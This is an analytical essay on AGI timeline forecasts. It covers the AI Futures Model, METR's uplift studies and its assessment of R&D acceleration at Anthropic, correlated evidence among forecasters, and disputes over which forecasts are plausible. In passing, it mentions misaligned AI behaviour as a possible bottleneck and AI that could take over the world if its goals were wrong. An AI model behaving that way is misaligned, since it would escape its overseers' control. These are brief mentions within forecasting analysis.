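Lifland's forecast is later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025, when his model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His adjustment is smaller this time because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly. He also worries that a shortage of suitable training data, which the model doesn't represent separately, could slow progress.

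Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own parameters for the first time, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%. He also saw reasons for an earlier forecast, such as preliminary results suggesting that AI already matched human experts at choosing research directions in some tests. But he thought that unknown factors should push the median later, and that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour by AI might become the bottleneck for coding and slow the growth of uplift.

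| Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that governments, for example, don't slow it down. The authors say they had not made this clear before, and that some of them had been assuming it while the group's documentation implied the opposite. Anyone who expects a slowdown would expect later dates.

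The medians span 26 months, but the upper ends of the forecasts' ranges differ by 40 years. Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers a little over three years, and Lifland's covers 43. Both have access to the same benchmark results, surveys and revenue figures, so most of that difference must come from how much each trusts the extrapolation. Lifland and Halstead allowed for the model being wrong, and that possibility limits how much agreement among its three settings can add to confidence in the result.

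### Measured and reported uplift

METR has studied coding uplift in two ways, by timing developers and by surveying people. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

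The ten who returned from the first study took 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These reductions correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, the source of Kokotajlo's lower bound.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours alone and 2 hours with AI. The participants also weren't engineers at a leading AI company, and they used the tools of late 2025.

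METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much AI had increased the value of their work and the speed at which they did it. The median answers were 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording, and 3x for speed. The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks, such as building a dashboard, that would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much. Value is closer to what an AI company would care about when deciding whether it still needed its engineers.

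METR suspects that Anthropic's surveys, which ask about speed, overstate the gain for this reason. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the one for Mythos Preview had 130, so a rise from one survey to another could partly reflect who answered. METR's own survey has weaknesses too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and in the 2025 experiment, developers had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group.

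The survey is a rough check on Kokotajlo's parameters that doesn't rely on Anthropic. The median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 2x matches his figure for the present. But uplift minus 1 grew only from 0.3 to 1 over the year, a doubling time of about 7 months. Using that doubling time would move the date from May 2028 to January 2029. The respondents' forecast for the following year implies a doubling time of 20 months, which would move it to late 2033. Neither date deserves much weight, because respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory a year later, and technical workers in general are not the best forecasters of AI progress. Still, the survey suggests that his growth rate is less certain than his figure for the present uplift.

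### A common cause for faster progress

All three methods assume that AI progress will continue at roughly its recent pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined that pace in April, using the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well they predicted the six months that followed.

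Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Of the curves tested, a pair of straight lines did best across the other three measures, with one line for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. At about the same time, companies also began using much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power per answer, so the analysis can't separate these causes.

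The finding means that the time horizon and the ECI sped up together, probably for the same reason. The speedup was in mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. WeirdML showed no change, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but there was also little early data to compare with. The study did not cover revenue or coding uplift, but both have probably benefited from the same advance, since programming is a large part of what AI companies sell.

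The analysis also leaves the argument with titotal unsettled. Two straight lines fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon mean two periods of exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at a finite date. But several accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned toward thinking that reinforcement learning explained the faster trend. He expected growth to fall back toward its long-run average, because companies could not keep expanding that kind of training as fast once it made up most of their computing. When the horizon kept growing quickly, he shortened his estimate of the doubling time. That was a reasonable response to the data, but it meant that the slowdown he had described would cause larger errors in all three methods.

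If the pace fell by half and the doubling time of uplift lengthened in proportion, the simple calculation would give early 2030 instead of May 2028. If the pace fell to a third, the date would be late 2031. The full model would give somewhat earlier dates because it lets AI speed up its own development. Even so, Kokotajlo's 10% chance of a date after April 2030 seems low for a forecast that depends on a trend only about two years old.

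## November 2026: several forecasts from one report

On 10 November 2026, less than three months after their August update, the AI Futures forecasters brought their dates forward by years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone substantially slowed development. They use this term for an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

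The forecasters say many things influenced them, most of all METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. They used several methods to forecast the milestone, and most of the dates fell in 2027. How strongly that agreement supports a 2027 date depends on how many of the methods rely on METR's report, or on the Anthropic data behind it.

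### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

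Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

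The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7x when it released Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

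The result also depends on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave METR results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4x. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was.

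METR combined all this into an estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions messier work may not have sped up as much. METR's team didn't fully agree on the estimate, though most of those on the project accepted it.

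METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about that because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

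Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

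### From 2x to 1.7x

METR's estimate of 2x includes every cause of faster progress. To forecast how AI will speed up its own development, Lifland and colleagues needed the part that AI causes, which they put at 1.7x. One gets about the same figure by taking AI's share of the excess over the old pace:

AI-driven speed-up = 1 + AI's share × (total speed-up − 1)

With index growth of 1.9x and a share of 80%, this gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72x. Other values that METR considers possible give very different results.

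| Total speed-up | If AI causes 50% of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x | 1.20x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2.00x | 2.60x |

The 1.4x row uses the growth rate for all developers' models. If that rate were right, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.3x at most. That would not have been very surprising, since Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

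Lifland and colleagues point out that speeding up overall progress by 1.7x is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If the pace of progress rises with the 0.4 power of effective labour, employees would have to be 3.8 times as productive to produce a 1.7x speed-up.

By this measure, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the same forecasters had judged that the world was moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

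### The methods and their sources

One method extrapolates the trend in AI's research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. It assumes AI progress stays at its recent rate and estimates when AI's taste would be good enough for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Another forecast extends the productivity gains that employees report, assuming exponential growth. A third uses a graph from Anthropic that shows how much of the company's research and development is done by AI at each level of automation. Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

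The report also examines how much AI's contribution to software research rises with each point on the ECI. That rise per point has been growing, and the report extends the growth in a straight line, once using employees' reports of their gains and once assuming that all the speed-up happened in the past 12 months.

Tom Davidson's toy model starts from a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough that progress keeps accelerating without more hardware. If that happens, the model gives superintelligence in about a year. The remaining method is the AI Futures Model itself, restricted to simulation runs that match METR's estimate.

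| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | What the date relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress, as in METR's report |
| Reported productivity | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of its own research |
| Uplift per ECI point, using staff reports | December 2027 | METR's estimate, the index and staff reports |
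| Uplift per ECI point, all within 12 months | July 2027 | METR's estimate and the index |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | An assumed software-only singularity |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to 1.7x | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

Nearly every recent measurement in the table comes from inside one company. METR's estimate isn't independent of the index and the staff reports, because METR used both, though it gave the staff reports little weight. If Anthropic's scores before 2025 were too low, METR's estimate would be too high, and so would the pace used for research taste, the uplift per ECI point and the filter. The dates forecast from them would all be too early.

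Two of the methods also share their structure. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the authors used the filtered runs of the full model to judge which of its settings were plausible. The research-taste method's dates of July and September 2027 therefore can't confirm the full model's date of February 2027.

The methods based on reported productivity and on automation levels share the least data, since neither relies on METR's estimate. They give dates of late 2027 and mid-2028, still much earlier than the authors' August forecasts. But employees who feel that AI has made them far more productive may also be more willing to believe that AI leads their projects, and the models that rated the automation levels were made by the same company.

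Revenue and METR's time horizon supplied two of the three methods in August, but neither appears as a separate method in November. Revenue would have been a useful check, because customers' payments don't depend on Anthropic's benchmarks or on how its engineers feel about their work. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks his guest why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled.

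### How the filter works

The AI Futures Model simulates AI development many times, drawing its uncertain settings at random for each run. Each run gives a speed-up for November 2026 and a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The filtered version of the model keeps only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7x by November.

They had to discard nearly all the runs, because even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by then. The remaining runs have a median date of February 2027, three months after the forecast.

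Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2x in May, made the dates later. With so few runs near 1.7x in November, the November condition had mostly selected runs on an explosive path, and the May condition ruled many of them out. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is already very fast, since the excess over the old pace grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. But a typical run that passed only the November condition had climbed even faster, from below 1.2x in May.

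### Treating an estimate as a fact

The filter treats 1.7x as if METR had measured it exactly. A forecaster who allowed for measurement error would keep slower runs too, giving them less weight the further they were from 1.7x.

Suppose the model's median for November was a 1.25x speed-up, with a 4% chance of at least 1.7x, and METR's work implies a speed-up of 1.7x, with a 90% range of 1.13x to 2.55x, similar to the range in the 80% column above. Treating both as bell curves on a logarithmic scale and multiplying them gives a median of 1.39x. The chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x rises from 4% to only 8%, whereas filtering makes it a certainty. Even history matching, the method climate scientists use to discard models, would keep a run at 1.25x, because it is only about 1.2 standard deviations from the estimate.

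This calculation is only as good as the model's 4%, and a result with such a low probability under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster initially gave a 20% chance that the model was wrong in a way that would raise the probability of a 1.7x speed-up to 30%. If the speed-up then turned out to be 1.7x, she should raise the chance that the model was wrong from 20% to 65%. A filter can't represent this doubt, because every run it keeps comes from the same model.

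The surviving runs may also have reached 1.7x for the wrong reason. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. The report gives this as one reason why the filtered date is earlier than those from the research-taste method. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. McCandlish likewise wrote that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

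If AI is mostly speeding up coding and experiments that humans choose, it could produce the same 1.7x speedup with much weaker research taste. The next steps would then take longer, because faster coding helps less once coding is no longer the bottleneck. A simulation that matches the present pace by assuming too much research taste would therefore forecast too early a date.

The authors know the model needs changing. They considered several explanations for why it had underestimated the speed-up, including different settings and changes to its structure, but came to no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations involves AI that is already close to the Automated Coder level at coding. They published quickly because the subject is urgent, and they invited corrections, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

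### Several forecasters move at once

On 16 November Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told Patel there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz covers Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures group together in a post about people reconsidering their timelines in response to METR's report.

Treating these forecasts as separate evidence for an early date would count METR's report several times. Christiano also had other evidence. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning research. This evidence is partly independent of METR's report,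 though the mathematical results come from the same generation of AI models.

The overlap grows as people react to one another. The day after Christiano's interview, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview had added to his reasons for expecting transformative AI within months. His reaction is reasonable, since Christiano is well informed. But anyone who has already taken account of METR's report and Christiano's views learns little from Häggström's forecast.

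A comment by Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, is a subtler example. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would be in charge of most internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. He noted that this was in line with other methods. But one of the methods in the AI Futures update extrapolates the same data, so those two forecasts should agree even if the data are misleading.

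The forecasters also know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as part of a small world. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, now works at METR and is married to Christiano. People who talk to each other regularly are likely to find the same arguments convincing, though this doesn't make anyone's forecast wrong.

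### Was it news?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find, and says he made only minor changes to his own views.

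There were other hints. In July Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were merging that AI had more than doubled their effective research output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. In August Anthropic published a report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the report's private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

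Someone who had taken these figures seriously would have changed their forecast less in November but ended up with a higher estimate. In the calculation above, the forecaster started at 1.25x and finished at 1.39x. If she had started at 1.5x, with the same spread, she would have moved only to 1.56x after seeing METR's estimate, with a 28% chance of at least 1.7x. A large change in a forecast can therefore reflect earlier inattention as well as strong new evidence.

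Mowshowitz also thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and objects to treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. In *AI #194*, he advises readers to be ready both for 2027 to go crazy and for things to look mostly normal when 2029 arrives.

Mowshowitz is partly unfair to the people he criticises for updating late. Until November, most of the evidence for a large speed-up came from companies describing their own success. METR had access that no other outsider had, takes no payment from AI companies and, as he notes, had not expected a substantial acceleration. A number from METR is therefore stronger evidence than the same number in a product announcement, even when both rest on the same data.

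### When one source should outweigh many

That is also the best argument for a large update. Equally accurate lines of evidence with a correlation of 0.5 are never more informative together than two independent ones, so a single source is more informative than all of them combined if its typical error is less than 71% of each line's. METR could easily be that much more accurate than someone who fits curves to public benchmarks, because it saw the unreleased models and could check whether faster growth in training compute explained the results.

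METR's report also tested the simulation of AI progress that all three August methods shared. Direct evidence from inside a leading company could show that the simulation was too slow, whereas comparing the methods could not. It made sense to revise all three methods at once when the simulation changed.

The argument justifies substantially raising the probability of an early date, but not February 2027 in particular, because that date depends on the 1.7x figure being exact and on the model's account of what happens next. Lifland and colleagues didn't adopt the filtered date as it stood. They said a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive at some point in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

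METR's independence from Anthropic also matters. Anthropic supplied the data, withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and decided which evidence the public could see. It was also preparing to sell shares on the stock market, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR disclosed that one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and says its new rules would require such a person to step aside. There is no sign that any of this changed the result, but METR's future access depends on companies' goodwill.

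### Replies and further evidence

Sceptics have mostly objected to what METR's report leaves out. Mother Jones quotes one who complained that it "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence of better quality. In late November, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% in an interview in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

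The most useful comparison comes from OpenAI, which in November published its own research on how AI affects its progress, with richer data than Anthropic had allowed METR to show. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. Its staff still found AI valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

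This evidence comes from another company's models and staff, so a flaw in Anthropic's index or its early scores could not have caused the difference. It makes a general doubling in the pace of AI progress less likely, but it doesn't rule out a doubling at Anthropic, and only one company has to build a Superhuman AI Researcher for the forecast to come true. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had its own reasons for choosing what to publish.

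OpenAI has since released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI proposed it as a way to track progress. It avoids some of the problems of benchmark scores but captures little of the gains models make in later stages of training.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress "in the coming weeks". An analysis based on the same index and the same staff would add little to METR's, even if the two agreed closely. Scores for Anthropic's models from 2023 to 2025 on tests outside the index would be more useful, because they could show whether the company sped up or had only looked slow before.

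## Disputes over which AI forecasts are plausible

Informed forecasters still disagreed widely after METR's November report, so anyone who combines their forecasts has to decide which ones are plausible enough to include.

Climate scientists can discard a model if its results differ from observed warming by more than known errors can explain. AI forecasters have no comparable check, because the milestone they are predicting hasn't happened. This year's benchmark scores fit a date of 2030 or 2050, depending on whether progress continues, so they rarely rule out a date on their own.

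Two forecasts that seem to clash may also concern different events. In April 2026 the research organisation RAND released *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which separates the date when a company first builds a capable system from the dates when businesses use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. These dates can be far apart. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, though software spreads faster. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

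### A 0.4% chance by 2043

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043. Their demanding definition, taken from an Open Philanthropy essay contest, required AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that had to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

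| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run, per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
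| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Only two of the ten figures are below 46%, but the product of all ten is very small. Ten steps at 58% each would give about the same result, and reaching 10% would require about 79% each.

Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a plan has two steps, each of which succeeds 50% of the time when considered alone. If the steps are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. If each succeeds whenever the other does, both succeed 50% of the time. Multiplying the two stand-alone figures gives 25% in either case, which is too low in the second.

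Several readers suspected Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of this mistake. One pointed out that cheap AI and mass production of chips are probably correlated. If all ten figures were stand-alone probabilities and the steps were fully dependent, the joint probability would equal that of the least likely step, 16%, which is forty times the published estimate.

Sanders replied that the figures were already conditional. The 46% for chips and power, for example, assumed a world already on track for AGI and would have been much lower otherwise. He and Allyn-Feuer had also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation for such a world. Conditional probabilities can be multiplied however closely the steps are linked. In the fully dependent example, the second step has a 100% chance once the first has succeeded, so multiplying 50% by 100% gives the correct answer of 50%.

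This is a good reply to the objection about arithmetic, but it makes the inputs much harder to estimate. For the last step, a forecaster has to imagine a world where the other nine have already succeeded, and can easily picture one too much like the present. One reader thought this had happened with the estimate for depressions. He argued that an economy where AI already does a fifth of today's tasks should be far less likely to have a severe depression than history suggests. If forecasters judge every step somewhat too hard for the same reason, the errors compound. Halving each step's chance of failure would raise the joint probability from 0.4% to 12%.

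Paul Christiano objected instead that AGI doesn't need every step to go well, since better algorithms could make up for expensive chips or clumsy robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, or about 3%, when the actual chance is 50%. Sanders answered that the paper had averaged over a wide range of computing requirements, and had counted wars and other shocks only when these would push AGI past 2043. He thought the main disagreement was over how quickly AI would improve itself.

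Other readers brought up the "multiple stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps. One of them replied that Yudkowsky had based the idea on only two examples, and that nobody had shown that the method does worse than the alternatives. That seems fair, and the ten-step method is no reason to discard the estimate. But modest changes to its inputs can change the result more than tenfold, so we can conclude little more from the 0.4% than that its authors thought AGI by 2043 very unlikely.

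### No mechanism, or no obstacle

Some people dismiss forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028 because they see no mechanism that could produce it so soon. According to the RAND review, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and can't plan. In 2024 he expected human-level AI to take several years "if not a decade", and possibly much longer. A stronger version of this view is that current systems also couldn't invent the architecture that would replace them.

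*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) is an interview with Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, who gives several reasons why AGI could be more than a decade away. He lists 14 common errors in thinking about timelines, including the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, meaning a series of small improvements.

Sceptics can also point to failures on unfamiliar problems and to a limited supply of training data. The RAND review cites an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. But the main study it cites on faulty reasoning dates from 2024, and rapid gains in mathematics since then have weakened that evidence.

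Others find dates after 2045 implausible because they know of no obstacle that could hold up AGI for two decades. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects this to happen as AI that is good at coding and research helps to build the next generation of models. A year earlier, he had said that AI this capable would "almost certainly" arrive by 2030. People who share his view note that performance has kept improving predictably as developers increased computing power and data by several orders of magnitude.

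Each side treats its failure to think of something as evidence that it doesn't exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would have been to think of it if it did exist. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that some obstacle will delay AGI until after 2045, and thinks that if there is such an obstacle, researchers had a 50% chance of identifying it by now. Learning that they haven't found one should lower her estimate to about 18%. To dismiss late dates altogether, she would have to be nearly certain that researchers would already have seen any such obstacle.

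The case against early dates has weakened recently. AI that speeds up AI research is a specific mechanism for reaching them, and METR has now tried to measure it inside a leading company. OpenAI's estimate for its own research is smaller, so there is still good reason to doubt that progress will be fast enough for 2027, but the dispute is now about speed rather than whether any mechanism exists.

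### Grounds for leaving a forecast out

Forecasters who exclude an estimate usually have a reason that sounds sensible. Some of these reasons can be applied without seeing the predicted date, which makes it harder to exclude an estimate merely because that date is unwelcome.

| Ground for exclusion | Usable before seeing the date? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible definition | Yes | Few forecasts may remain |
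| Failed track record | Yes, if scored on other questions | Skill may not carry over to AGI |
| Commercial interest | Yes | Well-informed people are excluded |
| Conflict with observed progress | Yes, if the forecast has parts to check | Recent progress may not continue |
| Distance from the other forecasts | No | The only independent forecast may go |

An incompatible definition is the soundest of these grounds for excluding a forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition required cheap robots, so their estimate shouldn't be averaged with forecasts of an Automated Coder, which doesn't need robots. Their estimate isn't wrong for that reason, and can still be averaged with forecasts about physical work.

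Track records are harder to use because no AGI forecast has reached its predicted date. The RAND review cites an analysis of 95 past AI predictions that found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed ones. Forecasters' records on other questions may not carry over to AGI. Sanders had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, yet told Christiano not to put much weight on them. Almost everyone would fail a test based on recent AI progress, since Benjamin Todd found that most forecasters had expected too little progress and company leaders too much.

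Commercial interest is a reason to ask for more evidence, but a poor reason to exclude a forecast. Early dates help AI companies raise money, but those companies also have the best data on how fast their models are improving. An employer's interest doesn't determine what its employees think. Sanders, for example, worked at OpenAI when he helped produce the 0.4% estimate.

Comparing a forecast with observed progress comes closest to the climate scientists' test. This works when the forecast contains something people can already check. To estimate the cost of running an AGI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that matching the brain takes about a million operations per second for each synapse. Christiano read this as at least 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain, about 100,000 times Cotra's figure. He argued that if that were right, matching human vision should have taken millions of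 times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI already did as well as people on some visual tasks.

Sanders denied that their estimate implied this, but said he could be persuaded to lower it by a factor of 10 to 100. That would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% for running costs and raise the final probability to between 0.6% and 0.9%. Checking a component like this can correct a forecast without discarding it, even if the checker doesn't know when the AI will arrive.

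Distance from the other forecasts is the weakest reason to exclude a forecast as implausible, because the outlier may be the only one that doesn't share the others' assumptions. How much the exclusion changes the combined forecast depends on how the forecaster summarises the rest. If five forecasters give medians of 2029, 2031, 2033, 2036 and 2071, dropping the last moves the mean of those dates from 2040 to about 2032, but moves their median only from 2033 to 2032.

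| Forecasts kept | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2040 | 2033 |
| Without 2071 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Without 2029 and 2071 | 2033 | 2033 |

Dropping the latest forecast moves the mean by almost eight years but the median by only one, so using the median removes most of the temptation to trim. But the median would be the same if the latest forecast were 2171 instead of 2071, so it doesn't show how late some forecasters think AGI could arrive. In an equal mixture of the five forecasts, the 2071 forecaster contributes a 10% chance of a date after 2071, and trimming removes all of it. Dropping both the earliest and latest forecasts is fairer, provided that the rule was chosen beforehand, but it also cuts off the tails.

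### The case for broad timelines

In the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people shouldn't choose between early and late dates. He thinks they should hold a wide distribution because well-informed people continue to disagree. Someone with a narrow distribution has to assume that equally capable people who disagree with them are very unlikely to have judged the question better.

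He adds that many of these people have wide distributions themselves. At that time Kokotajlo, known for forecasting early dates, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, which overlap considerably despite their different medians, would be a reasonable approach.

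Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. According to Wiblin, Ord still gave 2038 in August but couldn't rule out such AI arriving within the next nine months.

The argument from Kokotajlo's wide range has held up less well, because by August his 80% interval for the Automated Coder covered little more than three years. That milestone is easier to reach than superintelligence, for which his range once ran from 2027 to 2195, according to one reader of the essay. How broad a forecast should be therefore depends on the milestone. Breadth also has a drawback, because any probability given to the 2090s has to be taken from other decades.

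Ord warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle planners to believe whichever date is convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear doesn't work either, because it may clear only when it is too late to prepare. He recommends that governments hedge against early dates, and that people working on AI safety also start some projects that take five years or more.

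Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Suppose a five-year project would achieve three times as much as a quick one if it finished in time. The long project is worth 2.4 times as much as the quick one at Ord's 20%, and 1.5 times as much to someone who puts the chance at 50%, so both would choose it. If the long project would achieve only 1.5 times as much, it is worth 1.2 times as much as the quick one to Ord and 0.75 times as much to the other person, so only Ord would choose it.

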